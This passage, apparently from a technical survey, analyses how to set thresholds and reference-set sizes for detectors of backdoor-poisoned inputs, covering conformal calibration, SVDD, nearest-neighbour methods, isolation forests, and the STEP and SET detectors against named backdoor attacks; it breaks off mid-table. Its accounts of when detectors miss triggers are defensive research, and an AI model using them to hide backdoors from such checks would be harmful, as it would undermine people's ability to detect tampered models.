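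Without the extra margin, the true false positive rate often exceeds the target, so *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) warns against simply matching the observed rate to the target. The conformal rule has the same limitation, and with 999 samples about 46% of calibration sets give a true rate above 1%. ITRC's *appendix a upper limits used to estimate background threshold values*, guidance for deciding whether a site is contaminated, states that using the 95th percentile of background measurements as the cutoff leads to more false positives and potentially to needless clean-ups, especially when investigators compare many new measurements with it.

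### A Student-t limit

A defender with ten clean samples can't use either rank-based rule at 1%. A threshold that low in samples has to come from an assumption about the shape of the distribution. If clean scores are normal, with sample mean m and sample standard deviation s, the Student-t prediction limit is

threshold = m + t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where t is the 99th percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the square root accounts for the variation of the new score and the 1/n for the error in the estimated mean. Student's t distribution has heavier tails than the normal, to allow for the error in s. SCR, the detector of Yang and colleagues, uses a limit of this kind.

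| n | Multiplier of s | Average threshold | Poisoned inputs missed at the average threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 8.04 | 7.13 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 2.96 | 2.88 | 13% |
| 30 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 6% |
| 50 | 2.43 | 2.42 | 6% |

The average false positive rate is 1% in every row. More samples lower the threshold towards its ideal value of 2.33, so the normal region becomes more compact and the detector catches more poisoned inputs. Most of this gain comes by n = 30. When the threshold is the highest clean score, more samples have the opposite effect.

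Like the conformal rule, the limit holds the false positive rate only on average. A version called the normal tolerance limit holds it with 95% confidence by using larger multipliers, 3.98 for 10 samples and 3.06 for 30.

All this assumes that clean scores are normally distributed, particularly in the upper tail, where a small sample offers almost no evidence. Suppose they instead follow an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, with mean and standard deviation 1. With a very large sample, the limit approaches 1 + 2.33 = 3.33, and 3.6% of clean inputs score higher than that. More data won't help, because the formula converges on the wrong cutoff. The squared Mahalanobis distance is closer to normal but still skewed. With 50 Gaussian features and a known covariance, its mean is 50 and its standard deviation is 10, so the limit approaches 73.3 and flags about 1.8% of clean inputs.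 If the scores have unusually short tails, the limit is too high. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, it approaches 1.17, which no clean input can reach, so poisoned inputs that score between 1 and 1.17 are missed.

A sensible policy is to use the Student-t limit when there are too few samples to estimate a quantile, and to switch to the quantile once there are a few hundred. Transforming skewed scores first, for instance by taking logarithms, may help.

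### Splitting a small reference set

The rank-based guarantees require calibration samples that were not used to fit the detector, so defenders usually split the reference set. Vovk notes that this wastes data, because each sample is used for only one of fitting and calibration.

Suppose a defender has 200 clean samples and a detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance on 50 Gaussian features. If the defender could fit the detector on all 200 samples and already knew the correct threshold for a 1% false positive rate, a trigger would have to shift inputs by about 5.7 standard deviations for their average score to reach that threshold. Setting aside 99 samples for a conformal threshold leaves 101 for the fit, and the required shift rises to about 6.6. Even then, the achieved false positive rate could easily be 0.1% or 3%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence would take 299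 samples for calibration alone, more than the defender has.

*Neyman-Pearson classification* shows that the fitting and calibration samples affect different errors. Only the calibration part has a minimum size for controlling false positives. A poor fit doesn't invalidate the threshold, but it leaves clean and poisoned scores closer together, so the detector misses more attacks. A defender should therefore first reserve enough calibration samples for the target false-positive rate, then fit with the rest. If too few would remain for fitting, leave-one-out scores are a reasonable substitute, though the simple Beta formula doesn't apply to them exactly.

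*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) detects poisoned inputs to speech models by changing each recording and checking whether the model's predicted label changes. It applies 11 distortions that leave the words intact, such as background noise or a simulated room, and also mixes the recording with other speech at three strengths, five times each. Many triggers stop working when the sound is distorted but still dominate the prediction when other speech drowns out the words. A clean recording usually keeps its label when distorted but not when mixed with other speech. *STEP* scores the two kinds of response separately, using one-class detectors fitted to held-out clean recordings.

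Wang and colleagues divide their clean recordings into a part for fitting these detectors and a part for validation. They use the validation part to put the two scores on a common scale, compute each score's weight from its variance, and set the threshold for a target false positive rate. Each of these estimates adds some error when the validation part is small. The threshold also comes from the same recordings that determined the scale and the weights, so this isn't a strict conformal calibration.

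Against seven attacks on a speaker-recognition model, STEP achieved an average AUROC of 97.92% and an average equal error rate of 4.54%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the detector wrongly flags clean inputs as often as it misses poisoned ones. Finding that threshold requires poisoned samples, so neither figure measures how well the threshold set from clean recordings performed. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many clean recordings they used, and they don't test different numbers.

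The responses in STEP are also coarse. Eleven yes-or-no outcomes allow 2,048 combinations, and three flip rates based on five trials each allow 216, so many clean recordings may receive identical scores. The Beta distribution assumes no ties. With ties, the conformal rule still keeps the average false positive rate at or below its target, but the achieved rate may be well below it, which would reduce detection.

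### What conformal backdoor detection guarantees

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, built a backdoor detector around a guarantee of this kind. The defender has the finished model and, by default, 1,000 clean samples. The score is a Mahalanobis distance with a shrunken covariance, computed from the features in a late layer of the model. The threshold λ satisfies

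F(λ) = 1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where F(λ) is the share of the clean samples that score at or below λ. The square root is a safety margin. Xian and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the detector flags no more than a share α of future clean inputs, provided that α is larger than the margin.

For n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. A defender who asks for a 5% false positive rate therefore gets a threshold at the 99.3rd percentile, the eighth-highest clean score, and an average false positive rate of about 0.8%. The exact binomial rule would allow a threshold at the 39th-highest score with the same confidence. In the running example, this lower threshold reduces the share of poisoned inputs missed from about 6% to about 1%.

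For a 1% target, the margin exceeds α, so the detector uses the highest clean score as its threshold. The theorem needs more than 18,400 clean samples to cover a 1% target, while the exact calculation needs 299. The fallback almost certainly still keeps the false positive rate below 1%, since the chance of exceeding it is at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. But it has the same problem as the first rule, and in the running example it misses 22% of poisoned inputs, compared with 8% for the exact rule with the same samples.

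The margin is wide because it comes from an inequality that bounds the error by the same amount at every threshold. Bates and colleagues criticise such constant corrections as extremely conservative at low error rates. Their own correction also holds for all thresholds at once but shrinks in the tail. With 1,000 calibration samples and 90% confidence, it raises the smallest p-value from 0.1% to only 0.46%, which is still below a 1% target.

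The proof also assumes that the scores of the clean samples and of future clean inputs are independent and follow the same distribution. Xian and colleagues compute the mean and covariance from the same samples whose scores set the threshold, which makes those scores too low. To find enough shrinkage to hide the difference, they split the clean set, fit the distance to the larger part, and look for a shrinkage level at which a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds no significant difference between the scores of the two parts. They chose 0.5 for both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The check is useful but not conclusive, because the test is most sensitive near the middle of a distribution and the threshold lies in the tail.

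In the experiments, the measured false positive rates tracked the targets on both collections under all ten attacks. However, the plots cover targets from 0 to 100%, and at that scale a rate of 1% is hard to tell from 3%.

Increasing shrinkage to control the false positive rate can weaken detection. On GTSRB, raising shrinkage from 0.3 to 0.6 lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.71 against SIG, an attack that leaves the training labels unchanged, and from 0.77 to 0.67 against TacT, which is designed to hide in the model's features. Detection of most other attacks barely changed.

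The guarantee doesn't cover the detection rate. Xian and colleagues acknowledge that proving anything about that rate requires assumptions about the poisoned inputs. A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy the same theorem but flag poisoned inputs no more often than clean ones. The theorem also doesn't cover clean inputs from a different source than the reference set, such as photographs from a new camera.

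### When one input in 1,000 is poisoned

Because poisoned inputs are scarce, even a threshold that meets its 1% false-positive target exactly may produce mostly false alarms. If 100 inputs in 100,000 are poisoned, the detector in the running example catches 95 of them and flags 999 clean ones, so only 8.7% of its alarms are real. Catching all 100 would raise that share only to 9.1%.

Random error in the threshold matters more here than one might expect from a 1% rate. With 99 calibration samples, a defender with bad luck (the 95th percentile of the Beta distribution) would face nearly 3,000 false alarms, and about 3% of all alarms would be real. With 999 samples, equally bad luck would mean about 1,570 false alarms.

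The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half the alarms to be real. The detector would then catch 80 of the 100 poisoned inputs. A conformal threshold at that false positive rate requires roughly 1,250 calibration samples, and guaranteeing the rate with 95% confidence requires about 3,700.

Bates and colleagues also study the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which keeps the expected share of flagged inputs that are false alarms at or below a chosen level q. It sorts the p-values of a batch of M inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/M, and flags the first k inputs. They prove that this limit holds for conformal p-values, but only on average over calibration sets.

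The procedure can't make up for a small calibration set. With 999 calibration samples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. For q = 10% and M = 100,000, at least 1,000 inputs would have to reach that minimum for the procedure to flag any. In the running example only about 180 do, some 80 poisoned and 100 clean, so it flags nothing. It would need roughly 16,000 calibration samples to start flagging inputs, and would then flag a little over half of the poisoned ones.

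## When extra clean samples widen the normal region

A reference set can be large without being varied, as with a thousand photographs of stop signs in sunshine. Twenty photographs, each taken in different weather, would be more varied. Adding new kinds of input can widen the normal region a great deal, but adding more samples of the same kinds usually leaves it about the same or makes it smaller.

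### More samples of the same kinds

If the scoring function stays fixed and the threshold is always the 99th percentile of the clean scores, the normal region stabilises as n grows, because the sample percentile converges on the true one. For clean scores that follow the standard normal distribution, the true value is 2.33, and the typical error of the estimate is about 0.37 with 100 samples, 0.12 with 1,000 and 0.04 with 10,000. A threshold set at the highest clean score would keep rising, but only because the maximum tends to increase with sample size.

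If the defender also refits the scoring function, extra samples of the same kinds tend to shrink the normal region. In the earlier example with 50 Gaussian features, the correct 1% threshold was about 195 with 100 samples and 76 with unlimited samples.

A small random sample of clean inputs often misses rare clusters that a larger one includes. The larger reference set is then more varied, even though the distribution of clean inputs hasn't changed. If detection falls when a defender goes from 30 samples to 1,000, the cause may be a rare cluster among the new samples rather than the other 900-odd.

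### What makes the region grow

Even an ideal normal region has to grow to cover a new kind of clean input added to the reference set. This makes poisoned inputs harder to detect only if they resemble the new clean ones. For example, if an attacker's trigger is a yellow square, adding clean photographs of stop signs with harmless stickers might help the attacker, but adding photographs of stop signs in snow probably wouldn't.

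The region grows larger than necessary when one simple shape must enclose several clusters. A sphere or an ellipse around two distant clusters also covers the space between them, including places where no clean input falls.

Rescaling can have the same effect even with no gap between clusters. Many detectors divide each feature by its standard deviation in the reference set, so that features with large units don't dominate the distance. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 among the references, and a trigger moves it 6 units from its average, or 6 standard deviations. If photographs from other cameras raise the standard deviation to 3 without moving the average, the same trigger is only 2 standard deviations away, and a cutoff of 2.58 would accept it. In the original units, the width of the accepted interval has grown from 5.2 to 15.5.

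The amount of clean variation a detector must tolerate depends on the field. Ruff and colleagues note that in biomedical data, healthy people often differ from one another as much as they differ from patients, or more. They suggest using preprocessing and feature selection to reduce this variation before fitting a detector.

In practice, some anomaly detectors get worse with more training data. *Securing Your Transactions* (2012) compared several detectors on XML documents, a structured text format businesses use to exchange records. One detector, GDE, performed worse as the number of training documents rose, although the decline eased above 400. Three of the detectors did best with the smallest training set, 113 documents, while others improved with more. The number and variety of documents increase together in a learning curve of this kind, so it can't show which one caused the decline.

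### Two clusters with poison between them

An example with a single feature shows the effect of variety. Suppose clean inputs form two equal clusters, centred at −4 and +4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The trigger puts every poisoned input at 0. The defender wants a false positive rate of 1%.

If all the references come from the cluster at −4, a Gaussian fit has its centre at −4 and a standard deviation of 1. The 1% cutoff accepts inputs within 2.58 of the centre. The poison is 4 away, so the detector flags it. It also flags 1% of the cluster it was fitted to and all of the other cluster, for a false positive rate of 50.5%. Collecting ten times as many references from the same cluster would not change that.

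With equal numbers of references from both clusters, a single Gaussian has its centre at 0, where the poison is. Its variance is 1 + 4² = 17 (the variance within each cluster plus the squared distance from each cluster to the centre), so its standard deviation is 4.12. Setting the threshold for a 1% false positive rate makes the detector accept everything from −6.33 to 6.33, including the poison. The poisoned inputs have a score of zero, lower than that of any clean input, so the AUROC is also zero and no threshold can catch the poison without rejecting every clean input.

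A model with a separate Gaussian for each cluster measures the distance to the nearer centre. It accepts inputs in two intervals and flags the poison, which is 4 standard deviations from both centres.

| References | Model | Accepted region | Total length | False positive rate | Poison at 0 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| One cluster | One Gaussian | −6.58 to −1.42 | 5.15 | 50.5% | Flagged |
| Both clusters | One Gaussian | −6.33 to 6.33 | 12.65 | 1% | Accepted |
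| Both clusters | Two Gaussians | −6.58 to −1.42 and 1.42 to 6.58 | 10.30 | 1% | Flagged |

The detector fitted to two clusters accepts twice as much of the line as the detector fitted to one, and it still flags the poisoned inputs. A wider normal region is a problem only if it includes areas where poisoned inputs fall.

Much less mixing is enough to cause trouble. Let a share w of the references come from the cluster at +4. A single Gaussian then has mean −4 + 8w and variance 1 + 64w(1 − w), and these distances follow, in standard deviations:

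| Share of references from the cluster at +4 | Distance to the poison | Distance to the centre of that cluster |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 3% | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 12% | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.0 |

With the textbook cutoff of 2.58, the detector accepts the poison once about 2% of the references come from the second cluster. It doesn't accept the centre of that cluster until the share reaches about 12%. Between those two shares, the detector misses the attack and still rejects most of the unfamiliar clean inputs.

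Adding random samples from an unchanged distribution can make detection worse in this way. Suppose the second cluster accounts for 3% of clean inputs. A set of 30 references has a 40% chance of containing none of it, and then the detector catches the poison. In a very large set, the cluster's share is almost certainly close to 3%, which puts the poison only 2.2 standard deviations from the centre. The region has converged as expected, but its shape now includes the poison. Calibrating to a 1% false positive rate would make detection even worse, because the threshold would have to rise until it admitted two-thirds of the rare cluster.

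### Fitting a sphere

The smallest-sphere detector from the opening example belongs to a method called support vector data description, or SVDD, which Khan and Madden credit to Tax and Duin. In full, it chooses a centre a and a radius R to

minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here φ(xᵢ) is the feature vector of reference sample xᵢ, and ξᵢ is its excess, the amount by which its squared distance from the centre exceeds R². Samples inside the sphere have zero excess. The parameter ν (nu), between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for leaving samples outside.

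Suppose m samples lie outside the sphere and the defender raises R² by a tiny amount ε. The first term rises by ε, and the penalty falls by mε/(νn). Expanding the sphere therefore lowers the total whenever m is greater than νn, so at the best radius at most νn samples lie outside. By the same reasoning applied to shrinking the sphere, at least νn lie outside or on the boundary. With 200 reference samples and ν = 5%, at most ten lie outside and at least ten lie outside or on the boundary.

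At the optimum, the centre must also be a weighted average of the samples on the surface and outside it, and the interior samples have no influence on it. A few distant reference samples can therefore move the sphere a long way. For example, a large reference set might have 97% of its samples from the cluster at −4 and 3% from the one at +4, with ν set to 5%. Although this ν allows SVDD to leave out the whole rare cluster, solving the two conditions gives an accepted interval from about −5.9 to 3.2. The detector accepts the poison at 0 and flags 77% of the rare cluster.

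### What ν does not promise

The limit that ν sets applies only to the reference samples, so the false positive rate on new clean inputs can be far higher when n is small.

The case with no samples outside the sphere, which results from any ν below 1/n, shows how large the gap can be. Imagine n + 1 clean inputs, any one of which might be the new input. It falls outside the smallest sphere around the others only if it is one of the samples that fix the size and position of the sphere around all of them. In a space with d features, at most d + 1 samples do that. The average false positive rate is therefore at most

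(d + 1)/(n + 1)

With one feature, the two extreme samples always set the ends of the interval, so the false-positive rate is exactly 2/(n + 1), or 9.5% for 20 references, even though none of the 20 falls outside. With 50 features and 100 references, the upper limit on the rate is 50%. The true rate may be well below that, but the defender cannot tell from ν whether it is.

For fixed features and a well-behaved distribution, the share of new clean inputs outside the sphere approaches ν as n grows. A defender with a small clean set would do better to treat ν as a setting for the region's shape and calibrate the threshold on held-out clean samples.

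### Kernels and the one-class SVM

SVDD can produce curved or separate regions if φ is a suitable transformation of the data. φ is usually defined implicitly by a Gaussian kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs as exp(−distance²/(2σ²)). The fitted region contains the points whose weighted similarity to the references is high enough. The width σ determines whether the two clusters merge. With equal weights at −4 and +4 and a width of 1, the similarity is 0.50 at each cluster's centre and 0.0003 at the poison. With a width of 8, it is 0.80 at the centres and 0.88 at the poison, so the poison again looks more normal than the clean inputs.

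Khan and Madden report that wider kernels give rounder descriptions that depend on fewer samples, while tighter, more flexible descriptions need more data. With too few references, a narrow kernel encloses each one in its own small region, and new clean inputs fall between these regions. SVDD also starts rejecting clean inputs from sparse clusters when clusters differ greatly in density.

The one-class support vector machine (SVM), which came from Schölkopf and colleagues, separates the references from the origin with a flat surface instead of enclosing them. It chooses a direction w and an offset ρ to

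minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w · φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

and gives an input the score ρ − w · φ(x). The parameter ν has the same meaning as in SVDD, with samples on the wrong side of the surface taking the place of samples outside the sphere. With a Gaussian kernel every transformed vector has length 1, and the two methods produce the same region. Both treat the origin as the place where anomalies lie, which is an assumption about the attack that clean data can't confirm.

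### Learning the features as well

Soft-boundary Deep SVDD replaces the fixed transformation with a neural network and trains it together with the radius:

minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2) Σ ‖W_ℓ‖²

W is the set of network weights, W_ℓ is the weights in layer ℓ, and c is a centre that the designer fixes before training. The middle term is the same penalty as before, written without ξ. The last term discourages large weights, and λ sets its strength.

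A network could in principle solve the two-cluster problem by learning to output the absolute value of its input. Both clusters would then land around 4, and a single sphere there would cover them and exclude the poison at 0. But a network that sent every input to c would satisfy the objective even better. The radius would shrink to zero, and the detector would accept anything. Designers prevent this complete collapse by removing the network's constant terms and choosing c away from the output that zero weights would give. The network can still collapse partially, by discarding a direction that clean inputs vary in and a trigger uses.

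More varied references plausibly increase that risk, because the network must erase more differences to bring them all close to c. Training on only a few references instead leads to the overfitting already described for learned features. The defender then learns little even from the share of references outside the sphere. SET, the prompt detector of Li and colleagues, also learns its boundary during the fit, and it works best at a particular reference-set size.

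### Regions in several parts

The smallest region with a given coverage, the minimum-volume set, need not be a single piece. It consists of all the places where the density of clean inputs exceeds some level τ:

C = {x : p(x) > τ}

where p(x) is the density. For the two equal clusters at 99% coverage, τ is about 0.0072 and C is the pair of intervals in the table. The density at 0 is about 0.00013, more than fifty times too low. One sphere around the same data is longer by 2.35 units, and nearly all the excess is in the gap.

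This version assumes only that most clean inputs occupy a small, bounded part of the feature space, which Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. It doesn't assume how many clusters exist. Adding a new cluster to the references adds a piece to the region and leaves the space between clusters outside it. The density is hard to estimate, though. A Gaussian with one feature has two parameters to fit, while a region of arbitrary shape needs enough samples everywhere along its edge, and the number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of features.

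A practical method uses the distances between samples, which are short where the density is high. *Learning Efficient Anomaly Detectors from K-NN Graphs* (2015) computes the distances from each clean sample to its nearest neighbours, then trains a model to rank samples by these distances. The ranking becomes correct as the number of samples grows, and the paper also bounds how far the false alarm rate can deviate when that number is finite.

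### Nearest neighbours

The simplest detector of this type, on which Maurer's estimate is based, flags an input that is further than r from every reference sample. Its accepted region is the union of balls of radius r around the reference samples, so it can fit any number of clusters. Variants use the distance to the k-th nearest sample instead.

With a fixed radius, every added sample adds a ball, so the region can only grow. In the two-cluster example with r = 1, the chance that at least one reference lies within 1 of the poison rises from 2.7% with 20 references to 74% with 1,000. Over the same increase, the false positive rate falls from about 3% to about 0.01%.

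Recalibrating removes most of the problem. With 1,000 references, a radius of only about 0.07 gives a false positive rate of 1%, and the chance of accepting the poison is about 2%. Detection depends on how the poison's distance to its nearest reference compares with the distances between clean inputs. As n grows, the poison's distance falls from about 2.1 with 20 references to about 0.8 with 1,000, but the distances between clean inputs shrink faster.

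### Why a small subsample can beat the full dataset

Some experiments nevertheless found that nearest-neighbour detectors work better with fewer samples. In *Rapid Distance-Based Outlier Detection via Sampling*, Sugiyama and Borgwardt drew a random subsample from each of 16 datasets, 14 of them real, and scored every item by its distance to the nearest member of the subsample. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision (the share of alarms that are real) over all detection rates. With subsamples of 20 items, the method averaged 0.534, compared with 0.453 for a detector that used the fifth-nearest neighbour in the complete dataset.

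One dataset, Record, accounted for over two-thirds of that gap, with the small subsample scoring 0.933 and the full-data detector 0.002. On KDD1999, a collection of network intrusions, the full-data detector scored higher, 0.768 to 0.611. The number of samples also mattered less than it appears to in the headline comparison. When Sugiyama and Borgwardt varied only the subsample size, from 5 to 1,000, the average score peaked at 20 samples and changed by less than 2% over the whole range.

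Their explanation is a trade-off between two chances. Consider an outlier, a cluster of normal items in which every pair is less than δ apart, and a subsample of s items. The outlier scores above δ if every sampled item is further than δ from it, which has probability α^s, where α is the share of the data that far away. All the items in the cluster score below δ if the subsample includes at least one of them, which has probability 1 − β^s, where β is the share of the data outside the cluster. The chance that the outlier scores higher than the whole cluster is at least

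α^s (1 − β^s)

With α = 0.99 and β = 0.5, this probability is highest at s = 6, where it is about 93%. It falls to 82% at s = 20 and 37% at s = 100. Small subsamples do best under this theory, but the best size rises when the normal data form more clusters, because the subsample must include items from every cluster. If 99% of the data are normal items further than δ from every outlier, the best size is 7 samples for two equal clusters, 12 for three and 17 for four.

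The whole decline comes from α^s. If no sampled item can lie close to an outlier, α is 1 and the bound rises with s. In Sugiyama and Borgwardt's data, the items close to an outlier could be other outliers, because the subsamples came from the same contaminated data being screened. Contamination was often heavy. In the Ionosphere dataset, 126 of the 351 items were outliers, so a random sample of 20 items would include about seven outliers.

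A defender with a trusted reference set avoids contamination. An unusual clean sample close to the poison would also lower α, so the effect doesn't require contamination, but the experiments don't show that clean samples alone can produce it.

Experiments on larger samples are also limited because all the training sets contained anomalies. Three nearest-neighbour detectors were trained on up to 100,000 samples from each of eight datasets. On seven of the datasets, they reached their highest AUROC below the largest sample size. The exception was Smtp, whose anomalies lie very close to the normal clusters. For one detector, which averages over 100 subsamples, moving those anomalies further away reduced the best subsample size from 1,000 to 150. On one image dataset, increasing the number of anomalies from 25 to 553 made every detector less accurate and lowered the best sample size.

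The theory behind that work includes an upper limit on the AUROC with a factor of nα^n, where α is now the share of the training data that is normal. This factor peaks at 9 or 10 samples if 10% of the data are anomalies, at 99 or 100 if 1% are, and never if the set is perfectly clean. Another factor falls as distances shrink, so the theory allows the AUROC to decline even with clean data, but a falling upper limit doesn't prove that it does.

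### Averaging without discarding samples

Subsampling the reference set has a benefit even when the set is uncontaminated. The distance to a single nearest neighbour is a noisy score because it depends on where one reference sample happened to fall. A larger reference set shortens these distances but does not reduce their variation relative to their size.

Suppose clean inputs follow the standard normal distribution and the poison is at 3. Ranking inputs by their distance from the centre would give an AUROC of 99.7%. Now suppose the detector ranks them by their distance to the nearest clean reference instead. With a large reference set, this distance is approximately exponential for an input at x, with a mean inversely proportional to the density p(x). The poison then scores higher than a clean input at x with probability p(x)/(p(x) + p(3)). Averaging over clean inputs gives an AUROC of 97.4%,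 and adding more references does not change it.

Now suppose the detector treats each reference as a subsample of one, measures the distance to it, and averages all the distances. Inputs further from the centre have larger averages, and the AUROC returns to 99.7% without discarding any references. But this method would fail badly on the two-cluster example, because the average distance to the references is smaller from 0 than from most clean inputs. Subsamples there need to be large enough to include both clusters.

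Using more neighbours also reduces the noise. *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2019) tested nearest-neighbour detectors on a large collection of benchmarks, with k set to 3% of the sample size. These detectors failed only marginally more often than isolation forests, which train on small subsamples and had the lowest failure rate. A defender with plenty of clean references can therefore keep all of them and raise k along with n.

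### Isolation forests

An isolation forest finds inputs that are easy to separate from the rest. Liu, Ting and Zhou, in *Isolation Forest*, build each tree in the forest from a random subsample, and measure neither distances nor densities. The tree picks a feature at random, cuts the subsample in two at a random value, and repeats the process on each part until every sample is alone. An input that ends up alone after few cuts is probably unusual. The score is

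s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c)

where h(x) is the average number of cuts over all the trees and c is the number expected for a typical input. For subsamples of 256, a common choice, c is about 10.2. An input that takes 4 cuts to isolate scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44.

Small subsamples help with two problems that Liu, Ting and Zhou address in a later paper. Swamping happens when normal inputs lie so close to anomalies that the detector flags the normal ones. Masking happens when anomalies form a dense cluster, so isolating any one of them takes many cuts. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 inputs are poisoned and share a trigger that gives them similar features. A tree built from all the inputs would need many cuts to break up that cluster. A subsample of 256 would contain two or three poisoned inputs on average, which are much easier to isolate.

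A clean reference set rules out masking by poisoned inputs, because masking requires them to be in the training data. Swamping can still occur, because an unusual clean sample may lie near poisoned inputs. Liu and colleagues report that isolation forests also work well when the training set contains no anomalies, but this doesn't establish whether a small clean subsample is better than a large one.

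When the training data are clean, a poisoned input also cannot look more unusual within a single tree than the clean sample whose cell it falls into. This is because all the cuts fall between the lowest and highest values in the subsample, and each final cell contains a clean sample. With one feature and references between −6 and 6, inputs at 7 and 70 both land in the cell of the highest reference and receive its score. In the two-cluster example, the poison at 0 shares a cell with the innermost reference from one of the clusters.

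### Trimming a reference set

For detectors that rely on nearest neighbours, the quality of the features may matter more than the number of references. *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (2020) took image features from a network without training it on the normal images, then measured each test image's distance to the nearest normal ones. On CIFAR-10 it detected anomalies accurately with as few as ten normal images. A competing method that learned its features from the normal images lost accuracy quickly as their number fell.

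In the paper, mixing anomalies into the training images lowered the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour detector somewhat. Removing the half of the training images that lay furthest from their neighbours then improved accuracy significantly. This makes sense for a contaminated set, where isolated samples are often anomalies, but in a clean set they are more likely to be the only examples of rare kinds. The same trimming would probably discard the only photographs in snow, in fog and behind a branch from the 30 stop-sign photographs described earlier, and the detector would flag the next stop sign in snow.

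## SET: a detector with a best reference-set size

SET performed best with 1,000 clean prompts and worse with fewer or more. Li and colleagues, who built it, argue that prompts beyond 1,000 add intra-class variability (natural differences among clean inputs) and so enlarge the normal region. Their experiment shows that performance varies greatly with reference-set size, but it gives little support to that explanation.

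### Probing the image generator

SET screens prompts for text-to-image diffusion models. These models start from random noise and remove it over a series of denoising steps until a picture remains. At each step, cross-attention layers control how much each word of the prompt affects each part of the picture. A layer computes a table of scores S, one for every pairing of a word with a position in the picture. The softmax function turns the scores at each position into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer uses these weights to average the words' content vectors V. SET multiplies the scores by a factor λ before the softmax, which changes the layer's response to

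R_λ = softmax(λS)V

Raising λ shifts weight from the other words to the highest-scoring word, until that word has almost all of it. SET runs the model with and without the scaling and records the mean squared difference between the two responses.

For example, take a single position and two words, with scores of 1 and 0 and content values of 1 and 0. The ordinary response is 0.73. Setting λ = 7 raises it to almost 1, a squared shift of 0.072, and setting λ = 0.2 lowers it to 0.55, a squared shift of 0.033. If the first word is a trigger with a score of 4, the ordinary response is already 0.98, so the squared shift is 0.0003 with λ = 7 and 0.085 with λ = 0.2. The trigger makes the response less sensitive to λ = 7 and more sensitive to λ = 0.2, which is a reason to test both.

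SET uses five scaling factors (0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20), the first five denoising steps, and the cross-attention layers that divide the picture into a 16 × 16 grid. That gives 25 numbers per layer, or 125 for the five such layers in Stable Diffusion v1.4, the image generator in the main experiments. SET also scales self-attention, which links parts of the picture to one another, so that the disturbance spreads further, but it takes measurements only from cross-attention.

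Li and colleagues prove that when λ is close to 1, the average squared shift for a class of inputs is approximately

Γ(λ − 1)²

where Γ is the average sensitivity of that class. Clean and poisoned inputs therefore have different average shifts if their values of Γ differ. The proof assumes this difference, and it leaves open which class has the larger value. A defender can't simply flag large shifts, so SET learns the clean pattern and flags departures from it.

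The theorem has two other limits. The two classes can overlap even if their averages differ, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may not hold at factors as extreme as 0.2 or 20. In the two-word example, the trigger makes the response less sensitive near λ = 1 but makes it shift more at λ = 0.2.

### Where the clean samples enter

The 125 measurements for a prompt don't depend on the reference set. The number of clean samples, n, enters when SET turns these measurements into a verdict:

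1. SET standardises each measurement by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both come from the n clean prompts.
2. A small encoder converts the standardised measurements into a shorter vector. Its starting weights don't depend on n, but its trained weights do.
3. SET averages the n clean vectors, discards a small fraction that lie furthest from the average, and averages the rest. This trimmed centre, c, stays fixed from then on.
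4. Training adjusts the encoder and a radius R together so that most of the n vectors lie within R of c. It uses the soft-boundary objective described earlier, which comes from Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*.
5. For a new prompt, SET computes the squared distance from c and flags the prompt if the result exceeds R². This step uses n only through the quantities already fitted.

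R comes from the same samples that trained the encoder, so it has the weakness already described for SVDD and doesn't guarantee any particular false positive rate on new prompts.

### Results on five attacks

Li and colleagues tested SET on captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Of the five backdoor attacks, Rickrolling and IBA alter the text encoder, BadT2I poisons the training data, VillanDiffusion fine-tunes the part of the model that removes noise, and EvilEdit edits the cross-attention weights directly. IBA is the stealthiest because its trigger is a sentence structure rather than a particular word or symbol.

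| Attack | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rickrolling | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| BadT2I | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| EvilEdit | 83.4% | 65.1% |
| IBA | 92.9% | 64.9% |
| Average | 95.1% | 84.8% |

The best competing detector averaged an AUROC of 86.0% and an accuracy of 78.3%. SET had its largest advantage on IBA, where the next-best AUROC was 78.3%.

One competing detector had an AUROC of 5.5% on IBA because it separated the two classes well but in the wrong direction. Reversing its scores would have given an AUROC of 94.5%, higher than SET's, but a defender without poisoned examples wouldn't know to reverse them.

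In the EvilEdit test, all the poisoned prompts mention a cat, because the trigger is the phrase "beautiful cat", while the clean prompts are a random sample of captions. Some of the measured separation may therefore come from the subject of the prompts rather than the trigger.

### Five sizes, five scores

To choose the size of the reference set, Li and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system while leaving the rest at their default settings:

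| Clean prompts | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 | 37.8% | 54.9% |
| 800 | 61.8% | 63.7% |
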